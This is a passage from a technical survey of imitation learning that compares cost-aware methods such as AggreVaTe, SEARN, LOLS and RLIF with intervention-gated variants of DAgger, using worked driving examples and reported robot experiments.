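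Ross and Bagnell call this a *regret* guarantee and DAgger's an *error* guarantee. Regret here is the statistical term for the gap between a predictor and the best possible one, not the online learner's regret in ε_regret. DAgger's bound includes all remaining disagreement, even disagreement that no predictor could remove or that does no harm. AggreVaTe's bound first subtracts the cost of the best action.

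Suppose the expert passes ten traffic islands in a run of 100 decisions. It passes each one on the left or right at random, and both sides are equally safe. Any policy disagrees with the expert at half of the islands on average, so ε is at least 0.05. With u = 2, the islands add at least 2 × 100 × 0.05 = 10 to DAgger's bound on the loss, however well the learner drives. They add 0 to AggreVaTe's bound, because neither side has an extra cost.

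The new loss also changes which policy training selects in the two-policy example. In B's runs, one state is on the road and the other 99 are below the cliff, where no action changes the cost. Measured by the expert's cost-to-go, B's choices in these 100 states add a cost of 99 per run and A's add only 0.01, so training selects A even if B gathered all the data. A also has a lower loss than D, the policy with rare fatal errors, on the expert's own states, where A adds 0.01 per decision and D adds about 0.05.

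With limited data, the guarantee depends on how the system trains the policy. For least-squares regression with actions tried uniformly at random, Ross and Bagnell show that the loss in the long run is at most

2T√(|A|ε̂),

where |A| is the number of actions and ε̂ is the squared error of the best available regressor, beyond the noise in the recorded costs. With four actions, T = 100 and a typical prediction error of 0.1, ε̂ is 0.01 and the bound is 40. The typical error has to fall to 0.01 before the bound reaches 4. Some other ways of solving the cost-sensitive problem avoid the square root.

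### The narrow road by the cliff

The recorded costs are measured with the expert driving after the tried action, but the learner drives once training is over. These costs are therefore far too low in Ross and Bagnell's example of the two roads, where the expert takes the short road between the cliffs. No policy in Π can stay on that road, although some can drive the long, safe one.

Suppose that over a run of 100 decisions, the expert's total cost is 2 on the short road and 8 on the long one. The learner's would be 90 on the short road, because it soon falls off, and 10 on the long one. AggreVaTe records the expert's costs of 2 and 8 for the two turns, so the learner learns to take the short road. It ends up with a cost of 90, although Π contains a policy with a cost of 10.

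More data wouldn't help, since the records at the junction are accurate for the expert. The example is consistent with the theorem. The learner's errors on the narrow road count towards ε_class, so Tε_class is 88, and 2 + 88 is exactly the learner's cost. A designer who saw such a large ε_class would know something was wrong, but not that the mistake was made at the junction. DAgger wouldn't help either, because the expert's label at the junction is also the short road.

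### One record per run

AggreVaTe also needs many more runs than DAgger, because each record takes a whole run. With T = 100, DAgger can collect 10,000 labels in 100 runs, while AggreVaTe needs 10,000 runs to collect as many records. The expert has to finish each of those runs, which takes about half the steps on average, or roughly 495,000 decisions in total.

The records that matter most can be scarce. If B gathers the data in the two-policy example, only one record in a hundred comes from the road. If each action is chosen at random from three, only one record in 300 shows the cost of driving over the edge.

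Ross and Bagnell consider the work of obtaining the expert's cost-to-go less of a problem in *structured prediction*, where a program builds an output such as a parse tree piece by piece, because the cost-to-go can often be computed quickly from the correct answer.

The 2014 paper contains no experiments, so the evidence for training on costs-to-go comes from related methods, some of them older than AggreVaTe. These methods differ mainly in which policy finishes the run.

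### Whose cost-to-go to use

SEARN, which Daumé and colleagues designed for structured prediction, uses the current policy to measure the cost of each action. DAgger beat a simplified form of SEARN in the Super Mario Bros. experiment. Training starts from a policy that can see the correct answers. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy on every training example, tries every possible action at each step and completes the output with the current policy. It trains a new classifier on the resulting costs and mixes it into the current policy, so that each decision uses the new classifier with a small probability β and the old policy otherwise. At the end, the designer removes the initial policy from the mixture.

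The method can use any loss that a program can compute for a finished output. This matters in tasks such as finding gene names in text, where most words are not part of a name. Daumé and colleagues observe that counting mislabelled words often favours a system that finds no names over one that finds some correctly and gets others wrong. Weighting the words differently doesn't completely solve this. A score for whole names does, but it can't be divided into separate losses for each word.

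SEARN's guarantee depends on changing the policy very slowly. In each round, a run uses the new classifier exactly once with probability about Tβ, and SEARN has measured the resulting loss. A run uses it two or more times with probability about T²β²/2, and the proof then assumes the worst possible loss. Daumé and colleagues set β to 1/T³, which makes the second case negligible even over the 2T³ log T rounds needed to phase out the initial policy. For T = 100, that is about nine million rounds. In practice, they choose β by testing on held-out data and stop much earlier.

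Completing every output with the current policy is slow, so many users of SEARN let the initial policy finish instead. According to Daumé and colleagues, on easy problems this works about as well as averaging over many runs of the current policy. It usually works better than a single run, which is noisy. Ross and Bagnell later showed that SEARN with this shortcut is a special case of AggreVaTe, which gave the shortcut a theoretical justification.

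*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) combines the two approaches in an algorithm called LOLS (locally optimal learning to search). The learner acts until it reaches the sampled state. After the tried action, a single random draw selects either the expert, with probability β, or the learner to finish the run. With β = 1, LOLS is almost identical to AggreVaTe.

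At the junction with β = 0.5, LOLS records an average cost of (2 + 90)/2 = 46 for the short road and (8 + 10)/2 = 9 for the long one, so the learner takes the long road. It would switch back to the short road only if the expert finished more than about 93 per cent of the runs. These figures assume that the learner can already drive the long road. Early in training it may fail to stay on either road, so its own runs give little information about which one to take. For this reason, Chang and colleagues advise against having the learner finish every run. Doing so turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the outcomes of its own attempts.

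The fourth method comes from the 2014 paper and reverses AggreVaTe. In *no-regret policy iteration*, or NRPI, runs begin in states drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses, often the states the expert visits, and the learner finishes them. Ross and Bagnell recommend it when no policy in Π is as good as the expert. In the long run, for every policy π′ in Π, the method finds a policy with a cost of at most

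J(π′) + T·Q_max·D,

where Q_max is now the learner's largest cost-to-go and D measures how far the chosen states are from those that π′ visits. With T and Q_max both 100, D has to be below 0.0001 to keep the last term below 1.

The two-road example shows how demanding that is. The expert never takes the long road, so it visits only states at the junction and on the narrow road. A learner that starts only from these states gets no practice on the long road, which it should take, and D is close to its maximum of 2 for policies that use that road. The designer has to add starting states along the long road, which requires knowing that the learner should go there.

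The table compares the methods on this example, under the assumption that the learner can drive the long road at a cost of 10. It includes AggreVaTeD, a version of AggreVaTe for neural networks.

| Method | Who reaches the sampled state | Who finishes the run | Cost recorded for the short road | Cost recorded for the long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTe and AggreVaTeD | Learner | Expert | 2 | 8 |
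| SEARN | Current mixture | Current mixture | 2 at first, 90 at the end | 8 at first, 10 at the end |
| LOLS with β = 0.5 | Learner | Expert or learner, equally often | 46 | 9 |
| NRPI | Designer chooses the states | Learner | 90 | 10 |

### What the LOLS experiments show

Chang and colleagues tested the choice of finisher on dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. They used newspaper text and three experts. The first expert always took the best available step, the second did so only when the right step was obvious and otherwise acted arbitrarily, and the third always acted arbitrarily. The scores are the percentages of words linked correctly when the learner chose the steps leading to the sampled state.

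| Who finishes | Optimal expert | Partly arbitrary expert | Arbitrary expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Expert or learner, equally often (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

With an optimal expert, AggreVaTe's arrangement and LOLS do about equally well, and both beat letting the learner finish the run. Replacing the optimal expert with an arbitrary one lowers the score by about 15 points for AggreVaTe's arrangement and about one point for LOLS. SEARN scored 84.0, 81.1 and 63.4 with the three experts. When the optimal expert also chose the actions leading to the sampled state, the score fell from 90.7 to 87.2 because of covariate shift.

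The evidence for LOLS is weaker on the other two tasks. In labelling words with their parts of speech, AggreVaTe's arrangement got 95.6 per cent right, SEARN 94.9 and LOLS 94.1, although Chang and colleagues write that LOLS outperforms SEARN on all tasks. In detecting attacks on a computer network, the average cost was about 0.27 whoever finished the run, even with a bad expert. The experiments also test experts that are bad at the task, whereas the expert on the narrow road is good at it but impossible to copy. Letting the learner finish some runs should help in both cases, but Chang and colleagues measured the effect only with bad experts.

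The guarantee for LOLS is also limited. Chang and colleagues bound a weighted sum of two quantities, the learner's loss relative to the expert and the amount it could gain by changing a single decision. If the expert is poor, the first quantity can be strongly negative, and the bound then allows the second to be large. In that case the learner has at least improved on the expert, but reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take a number of updates that grows as 2ᵀ.

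### AggreVaTe for neural networks

Retraining a large network on all past records in every round takes too long. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, therefore update the network by gradient descent on each new batch of runs and discard the batch afterwards. The policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action, and for a finite set of actions the gradient is the average over the visited states of

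Σₐ ∇π(a|s) · Q*(s,a).

An update thus shifts probability from actions with a high cost-to-go to actions with a low one. At the same probabilities, an action with an extra cost of 99 has 990 times the effect on the weights of one with an extra cost of 0.1. For continuous actions, the system estimates the gradient from the actions the learner took. Subtracting the expert's expected cost in each state reduces the noise in this estimate without changing its average.

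Sun and colleagues tested AggreVaTeD on four simulated control tasks. CartPole involves balancing a pole on a cart, and Acrobot involves swinging up a two-part pendulum. Hopper and Walker involve controlling a one-legged and a two-legged robot. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. For CartPole and Acrobot, the expert's network supplied the costs-to-go directly. For the other two tasks, the system estimated them by having the expert finish runs.

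AggreVaTeD exceeded the expert's score by 25 per cent in CartPole, 5.8 per cent in Acrobot and 13.7 per cent in Walker, and reached 97 per cent of it in Hopper. When the learner in Acrobot saw only part of the state, a network with memory reached 92 per cent of the expert's score. The results are averages over ten trials for CartPole and Acrobot and five for Hopper and Walker. They are based on the best policy found up to each point in training, which a user would still have to identify.

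A learner can beat the expert because an action better than the expert's has a negative extra cost, so training favours it.

The baselines for the control tasks were two reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and a truncated natural policy gradient. Both learned much more slowly, and in Acrobot they often failed to improve because a random policy almost never reaches the goal within 200 decisions. Sun and colleagues did not run DAgger on these tasks, so the experiments show that an expert's costs-to-go speed up learning, but not that they work better than the expert's action labels.

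Sun and colleagues also compare AggreVaTe with reinforcement learning theoretically. In their example, a learner turns left or right at each fork in a tree and receives a reward at the end. Querying the optimal expert's costs at the first fork rules out half of the tree, while a reinforcement learner has to try the branches. AggreVaTe's total loss during learning grows with the logarithm of the number of states, and that of any reinforcement learning method grows at least with the square root of that number. But in this tree, a label giving the expert's action at the first fork would rule out the same half.

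DAgger appears in one comparison, on parsing handwritten algebra from images. The data set has 400 sets of equations, with 80 per cent used for training and the rest split between validation and testing. The score is the fraction of symbols linked correctly. Where there was a choice, the entries come from the ordinary gradient version. "Memory" means a recurrent network that stores information about earlier symbols.

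| Method | Network with memory | Network without memory |
|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTeD | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.813 | 0.325 |
| Cloning followed by reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.386 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.256 | 0.227 |

DAgger scored 0.832 in earlier work with a different kind of model, a kernel support vector machine. AggreVaTeD beats DAgger by 0.092 with memory but by 0.019 without it, and the reported spread of AggreVaTeD's scores is about 0.10. Much of the lead may therefore come from the network rather than the costs. The comparison with cloning is more informative because the networks are the same, but the states in the training data and the loss both differ.

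The expert can change during training. In *Dual Policy Iteration*, Sun and colleagues construct a new expert in every round by planning a moderate improvement on the learner's current policy, then train the learner on that expert's extra costs. AggreVaTeD is the special case in which the expert never changes. Because each new expert may depart only so far from the learner, its costs should be more realistic than those of an expert the learner can never match. The approach requires a known form of the cost function and a model good enough to plan with, at least near the states the learner visits.

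### When the last policy is good enough

AggreVaTe's guarantee, like DAgger's, applies to the best policy in the sequence. Finding that policy takes extra runs or leaves a risk of picking the wrong one, so practitioners often return the last policy. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, by Ching-An Cheng and Byron Boots (2018), analyzes when this is safe.

The counterexample has only two decisions. The state starts at 0. The first action, a₁, costs nothing and moves the state to θa₁ for some constant θ. The second action costs the squared distance between that state and the action. The expert always picks the action equal to the state, so its total cost is 0. The learner has to use the same number x for both actions, which gives a total cost of (θ − 1)²x². The best choice is x = 0, which matches the expert's cost.

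AggreVaTe never discourages a large first action, because an expert who takes over at the second decision would match the new state and incur no cost. As on the narrow road, the recorded costs are based on a recovery that the learner can't make. Training therefore only fits the second action to the states that earlier policies reached, and the new x is θ times the average of all previous values of x.

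With θ = 10 and a first policy of x = 1, the next three policies are 10, 55 and 220. The total cost rises from 81 to 8,100, then to about 245,000 and 3.9 million. With θ = 0.5 and the same start, the next three policies are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and the sequence approaches 0. Starting at exactly x = 0 would avoid the growth, but Cheng and Boots use a nonzero start to represent the small numerical errors of any real computation.

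In general, θ is the ratio of how strongly a change of policy can alter the training problem, through the states it visits, to how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. If θ is below 1, the policies converge, and the part of the last policy's loss that training can remove shrinks at least as fast as N^(2(θ−1)), up to constants. For θ = 0.5 this is 1/N. For θ = 0.9 it is N^(−0.2), so a tenfold reduction takes 100,000 times as many rounds. If θ is above 1, the sequence diverges on some problems, as in the example. These results assume a strongly convex loss and unlimited data in each round, although Cheng and Boots also give a version for finite samples. The results include DAgger as the case where the cost is the distance from the expert's action.

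A designer can stabilise training by letting the expert make a fixed share of the decisions during data collection, but the theory requires that share to be very large. For θ = 2 and T = 100, it must exceed 99.3 per cent, which makes the guarantee for the learner acting alone useless.

Adding a penalty to the training loss works better. The penalty can be the learner's distance from the expert's actions on the expert's own states, which amounts to keeping a share of ordinary demonstrations in the training data. If the penalty's weight λ is above θ − 1, the last policy converges, and the remaining error grows by a factor of at most about 1 + λ. With λ just above θ − 1, this factor is a little over θ.

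## Inferring costs from interventions, critical states and outcomes

AggreVaTe needs a measurable task cost and an expert who can finish thousands of runs from awkward positions. People teaching a robot or a car often provide neither and only show which action to take.

To help find the errors that matter, methods can use other information, such as how far the learner's action is from the expert's, how unsure the learner is, when a person takes over, or whether the run succeeded. Only some of this information depends on an action's consequences. Some methods use it in a *gate*, a rule that decides when control passes from the learner to the expert. Others use it to choose training examples or change the training loss.

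### SafeDAgger and predicted disagreement

DAgger uses a coin toss to let the expert make a decision with probability β. SafeDAgger, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2017), replaces the coin toss with a safety classifier. This small network predicts whether the squared difference between the learner's steering angle and the expert's exceeds a threshold τ. If so, the expert drives, and otherwise the learner does. The expert labels only the states the classifier flags, and each round retrains both the policy and the classifier.

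The safety classifier predicts disagreement with the expert, not danger, because squared error doesn't measure the consequences of an action. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. They chose this value so that about a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe, not because larger deviations caused crashes. They also compare the classifier to a value function, but the reward they assume is 1 if the learner acts exactly like the expert and 0 otherwise.

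SafeDAgger trains the policy with the usual squared error, so an error on a stored state counts the same as before. But the gate changes which states the system stores, and this can change which policy training selects. Suppose the data start with 1,000 road states from the expert, and the learner is policy D from the cliff example, which drives over the edge in one road state out of 1,000 and otherwise matches the expert. A perfect gate hands over only in the fatal states, so all the new labels come from there. D disagrees with all of these labels, while policy A, which makes frequent but minor errors, disagrees with a tenth of them. If training counts disagreements, it switches to A after about 110 new labels, or about 110,000 decisions, and the car never leaves the road in the meantime. But training would also switch to A if D's rare error were just as large but harmless, and it would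 then drop the better policy.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in the racing simulator TORCS, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program that could read the simulator's internal state, and the learner saw only a camera image. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 training examples. DAgger added the same number each round, but drew them at random from up to 390,000 labelled states, so it used up to 39 times as many expert labels. After the third round, SafeDAgger's policy drove perfectly on the test tracks, while DAgger's improved more slowly.

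The gate also works as a safeguard after training. A policy trained only on the expert's recordings completed all its laps when the classifier could hand control to the expert, who drove about 7 per cent of the time without traffic and 11 per cent with traffic. Predicted disagreement was therefore a good indicator of trouble on these tracks, where leaving the lane usually coincides with deviating from the expert.

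### DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and the learner's uncertainty

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) object in *DropoutDAgger* that SafeDAgger's single threshold on disagreement is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it, and they add the learner's uncertainty to the rule. They train the learner's network with dropout, which switches off random units, and keep dropout on while the learner drives, so the same state produces a slightly different action each time. The gate samples N of these actions. If at least a fraction p of them lie within a distance τ of the expert's action, the system carries out the learner's average action. Otherwise, it carries out the expert's.

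The same three researchers simplified the rule a year later. In *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), the learner consists of several networks trained for the same task. It may act only if two conditions hold:

- the squared distance between the networks' average action and the expert's is at most τ
- the variance of the networks' actions, which they call doubt, is at most χ.

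*CubeDAgger* (2025), a recent method for fast-moving systems, still takes this pair of thresholds as its baseline.

Both gates use doubt as a substitute for danger. Menda and colleagues reason that an expert avoids dangerous places, so a state unlike any in the demonstrations is more likely to be near one. This makes sense for a ditch that the expert never enters. It fails for an empty car park that is unfamiliar but safe, and for a cliff road that is dangerous even though the expert drives it every day.

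*DropoutDAgger* measured safety by the reward that expert and learner earned together during data collection. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, this reward is proportional to the distance covered, so "safety" there means that the learner didn't slow the robot down, not that it avoided accidents. Only DropoutDAgger kept the reward level with that of the expert acting alone. SafeDAgger's rule and plain DAgger both lowered it. In the second task, a car had to leave a room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit, guided by noisy distance measurements. DropoutDAgger and SafeDAgger's rule kept the combined system equally safe, but DropoutDAgger produced the best learner.

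### HG-DAgger and the human's judgement of danger

With DAgger, a human expert has to steer a car that doesn't respond, because the learner is controlling it. People steer by watching what the car does, so their labels get worse without that feedback. If control switches at random between the expert and the learner, the wheel seems to lag and the expert may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for "human-gated DAgger", therefore lets the expert decide when to switch. The learner drives until the expert thinks the car has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The system records labels only during these takeovers.

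The takeover is the first signal so far that reflects a judgement about consequences. A good driver ignores a small drift on a straight road but grabs the wheel when the same drift occurs next to a ditch. But HG-DAgger uses this judgement only to decide who drives and which states to label. Training weights all the recovery actions equally, whether the person was preventing a scratch or a fall.

Kelly and colleagues used a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels, followed by five rounds of up to 2,000 more labels each. In the test on a real car, with a virtual road and virtual obstacles, behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger did neither. Judging by the reported rates, the behaviour cloning and DAgger policies drove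 only about a kilometre each, and the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger is two events. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily.

HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to set a threshold for doubt, which EnsembleDAgger left to the designer. It records the learner's doubt whenever the person takes over and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, a trained learner collided 0.6 times and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 times when it started above it. Doubt therefore predicted the learner's failures well in this task, although it doesn't measure cost.

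### ThriftyDAgger and the chance of failure

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the learner all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot ask for help instead, so that one person can supervise several robots. Like EnsembleDAgger, it measures novelty by how much the outputs of several networks differ. Hoque and colleagues argue that this misses bottlenecks, which are familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as bringing a fork close to a person's mouth or putting an object on a shelf without knocking over its neighbours. The difference between the robot's action and the expert's isn't a reliable measure either, because a large difference may not matter when the gripper moves through empty space but can ruin the attempt when it closes on an object.

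ThriftyDAgger therefore adds an estimate of risk,

Risk(s,a) = 1 − Q_G(s,a),

where Q_G(s,a) is the discounted probability that the robot reaches its goal if it takes action a in state s and then continues on its own. The designer doesn't have to supply costs, but the system must be able to recognise success. A learned function estimates Q_G from both the robot's and the supervisor's steps. Unlike AggreVaTe's cost-to-go, this estimate assumes that the learner finishes the run. It would therefore give a high risk to the narrow road between the cliffs, which the expert can drive and the learner can't.

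Discounting makes the measure less exact. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a risk of about 0.39, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. A robot with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in ten steps has a risk of about 0.28. The measure also treats all failures the same, so a dropped cable and a broken arm both have a value of 0.

The person chooses a budget, such as handing over in 1 per cent of steps. The system then sets its thresholds so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed the novelty limit and 1 per cent exceed the risk limit. This controls the supervisor's workload, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of danger. A 1 per cent budget is too small if 5 per cent of the states are dangerous, and it still leads to requests for help if none are.

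Hoque and colleagues report that, with the gate still active after training, the robot and its supervisor together had a success rate of 100 per cent on both a simulated task and a physical cable-routing task. In a study with ten users, each looking after three simulated robots while doing another task, ThriftyDAgger raised the robots' performance by 80 per cent and the users' own by 58 per cent compared with the next best method.

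Like HG-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning on the supervisor's actions. Its estimate of failure never enters the policy's training loss. The table shows what each gate measures and where its labels come from.

| Method | When the expert takes over | What this measures | States that receive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A classifier predicts a large difference from the expert's action | Disagreement | Those the classifier flags |
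| DropoutDAgger | Too few of the learner's sampled actions are close to the expert's | Disagreement and uncertainty | All visited states |
| EnsembleDAgger | The average action is far from the expert's, or the networks differ too much | Disagreement and uncertainty | All visited states |
| HG-DAgger | A person thinks the situation is unsafe | Human judgement of danger | Those during takeovers |
| ThriftyDAgger | The state is unfamiliar, or success looks unlikely | Uncertainty and expected outcome | Those during takeovers |

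### Resampling critical states

A designer can also let the learner drive as in DAgger and then keep only the states that seem to matter. Prakash, Behl and colleagues tried this in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (2020), using the driving simulator CARLA with dense traffic and many pedestrians. They found that DAgger fills its dataset with uneventful driving. In the conditions used for training, DAgger's policy completed 46 of 100 test drives after the first round and 36 after the third.

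Their method gives each recorded state a score H(s) and keeps the state if H(s) exceeds α times the highest score. In the first round, this reduced about 15 hours of driving data to two hours. The training loss is still the absolute difference from the expert's steering, throttle and brake, but the selection gives critical states a larger share of it. Prakash and colleagues compared several ways of choosing these states. The table shows the number of successful drives out of 100 in familiar and new conditions.

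| States added to the data | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 36 | 40 | 18 | 24 |
| Large error in braking | 50 | 57 | 33 | 26 |
| Large error in all controls | 50 | 48 | 30 | 28 |
| High uncertainty | 39 | 36 | 23 | 27 |
| Expert states with the largest errors | 51 | 54 | 23 | 26 |
| Junctions and turns | 55 | 51 | 33 | 23 |

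Braking error is still a form of disagreement, but it reflects the designers' observation that most collisions and red-light violations happened because the car didn't brake enough. An error of 0.3 in the brake alone has the same average as errors of 0.1 in all three controls, but it is more likely to end in a crash. This is the kind of crude cost estimate that Ross and Bagnell thought might be enough. Simply choosing junctions and turns worked about as well.

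Uncertainty was the weakest rule, and in new weather it did worse than adding nothing. This is compatible with the results for HG-DAgger, because Kelly and colleagues tested whether a learner fails more often where it is unsure, while Prakash and colleagues tested whether training on such states helps. The two groups also measured uncertainty differently, and one learner used a few measured distances while the other used camera images. Differences of a few points in the table mean little, because in related tests the success rate of a single policy had a standard deviation of up to six points across evaluations.

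Selecting critical states can generalize poorly to new conditions. After three rounds, it reached a success rate of 57% in the training conditions, compared with 36% for DAgger, but only 27% in new weather, compared with DAgger's 38%. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When they limited the dataset to ten hours and replaced randomly chosen parts of the original demonstrations with the new critical states, the success rate was 58% in the training conditions and 54% in new weather.

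In the hardest test, with a new town and new weather, the final version had about the same success rate as cloning (25 compared with 26), but far fewer collisions with cars and pedestrians. Most of its failures were timeouts, partly because it stopped at red lights. The success rate doesn't reflect this improvement because it counts a late arrival and a collision as one failure each, just as the disagreement loss counts a wrong action at the cliff the same as any other.

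### Learning a score from takeovers

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did before the person took over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also use that data in *Expert Intervention Learning*. They assume that a person leaves the learner alone as long as its driving is good enough, even if the person would have driven differently, and takes over as soon as it isn't. Each takeover gives information about the actions that led to it, and each stretch without one suggests that the learner's actions were acceptable.

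The learner has a score function q(s,a) and always picks the action with the lowest score. Training divides the recorded actions into three groups, with a fixed threshold B:

- If the person didn't intervene, the score should be at most B. The loss is max(0, q(s,a) − B).
- If the action came shortly before a takeover, the score should be above B. The loss is max(0, B − q(s,a)).
- If the action is one of the person's own during the recovery, it should have a lower score than every other action a′ in that state. The loss is the sum of max(0, q(s,a) − q(s,a′)) over all a′.

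The total loss adds the first two terms to λ times the third. With B = 0, an unchallenged action with a score of 0.3 contributes 0.3, and one with a score of −0.2 contributes nothing. The learner can therefore differ from the expert without loss if the person accepts the result. This solves the cliff problem if the driver tolerates A's harmless drifting but takes over before D goes over the edge, because the method then favors A without being given a cost.

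However, the score is not a cost-to-go, because Spencer and colleagues don't require it to add up over time. The threshold only separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so a takeover that prevents a scratch imposes the same constraint as one that prevents a fall.

They also give an example in which learning only from recoveries fails. At a fork, only the left branch leads to trouble. Whenever the learner goes left, the person takes over and shows how to get out. A learner trained on these recoveries alone can copy them perfectly and still go left every time, because the recoveries include no examples of going right at the fork. The example is a little unfair to HG-DAgger, because Kelly and colleagues' version also keeps the original demonstrations, which would normally show the expert going right.

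The main experiment used a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Its score was a linear function of a few measured features, including the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the designers had already specified what might matter. The car had to learn a sharp right turn from human interventions. The table shows how many samples each method needed before the car stopped colliding, and how jerkily it steered at the end of training.

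| Method | Samples from the person | All samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Behaviour cloning never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned from half as many samples in total as expert intervention learning, and its final policy kept slightly further from obstacles. But its car weaved, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to training on abrupt recoveries. Expert intervention learning also used the driving that the expert did not interrupt, which made the car drive more smoothly. In simulation, expert intervention learning did best on both a corner and a straight hallway, although performance was measured with the same score that decided when the simulated expert intervened.

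### Interventions as penalties

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the learner copy the person's corrections. The method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to cause as few takeovers as possible. The person's actions are part of the data, but no loss term penalizes the policy for departing from them.

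This helps when people notice mistakes more easily than they correct them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitating the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment. Penalizing the takeover can instead teach the car to avoid the situation, because reinforcement learning assigns part of the penalty to the earlier actions that led there.

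The same property can help on the narrow road by the cliff. A person who takes over only when the car gets close to an edge would intervene often on the short road and rarely on the long one, so the learner would come to prefer the long road, unlike a learner trained with AggreVaTe. But if the person also takes over at the junction because they would have taken the short road themselves, the penalty wrongly pushes the learner toward the short road.

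In the simulations, a program took the person's place. It intervened with probability 0.95 if a reference policy's value function was higher for the expert's action than for the learner's by more than δ, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. In cost terms, it nearly always intervened when the learner's action added more than δ. With δ = 1, it would rarely intervene for A's errors, which add 0.1 each, and would nearly always intervene for B's, which adds 99. But an error that adds 2 would lead to the same penalty of −1 as B's.

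Luo and colleagues tested experts of different quality on Walker2d, Hopper and Pen, where a robotic hand must turn a pen. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert. The table shows the strongest and weakest expert for each task.

| Task | Expert's score | RLIF, informed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
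| Pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walker2d | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

So RLIF can learn to do far better than the person who corrects it, if the interventions come at the right moments. When they came at random, its score with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 19 in Walker2d. In Hopper it still reached 75, so timing can't account for the whole gain there.

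The comparison with DAgger and HG-DAgger is uneven because RLIF received information about consequences that the other methods didn't. RLIF's informed interventions depended on long-term performance, while in the DAgger and HG-DAgger runs the expert intervened at random or when the actions differed by more than a threshold. Even so, HG-DAgger with random interventions outperformed RLIF in Walker2d with the strongest expert, scoring 112.7.

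The theory follows DAgger's closely. RLIF's loss relative to the optimal policy is at most the loss of the expert or of the reference policy, whichever is smaller, plus

δε/(1 − γ),

where ε is a rate of disagreement and γ is the discount factor. The expression 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon T, and δ takes the place of the recoverability constant u, since the person stops errors that cost more than δ. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the added loss is 1, the same as A's total cost in the cliff example. DAgger's bound under the same assumptions always uses the expert's loss, so it can't be lower. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But they compare upper bounds, which don't always rank two policies correctly, although the bounds are exact in an example they construct.

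They also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in every test. It learned to unfold a piece of cloth in seven rounds and succeeded 95 per cent of the time. A cost function for the cloth would be hard to write because its shape keeps changing, but a person can easily see when the robot is going wrong.

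### Corrections and learned values in recent robots

Recent work on robots combines human corrections with estimates of how well an action will turn out. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes one such method, RECAP, in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025). It applies to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The robot practises each task in the real world while people correct it, and the system collects the robot's attempts, the corrections and feedback on the results. It then estimates the *advantage* of the recorded actions, which is the extra cost with the sign reversed, and gives this estimate to the model as an additional input. The model can then learn from both good and bad actions without treating them as equally worth copying.

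In RECAP, unlike in HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, the estimated consequences of an action affect how the policy learns from it. Unlike AggreVaTe, RECAP doesn't need an expert to finish a separate run for every record. Physical Intelligence reports that robots trained this way folded laundry in homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures combine the effects of corrections, practice and advantage estimates, and the failure rate doesn't show whether the remaining failures are minor or serious.

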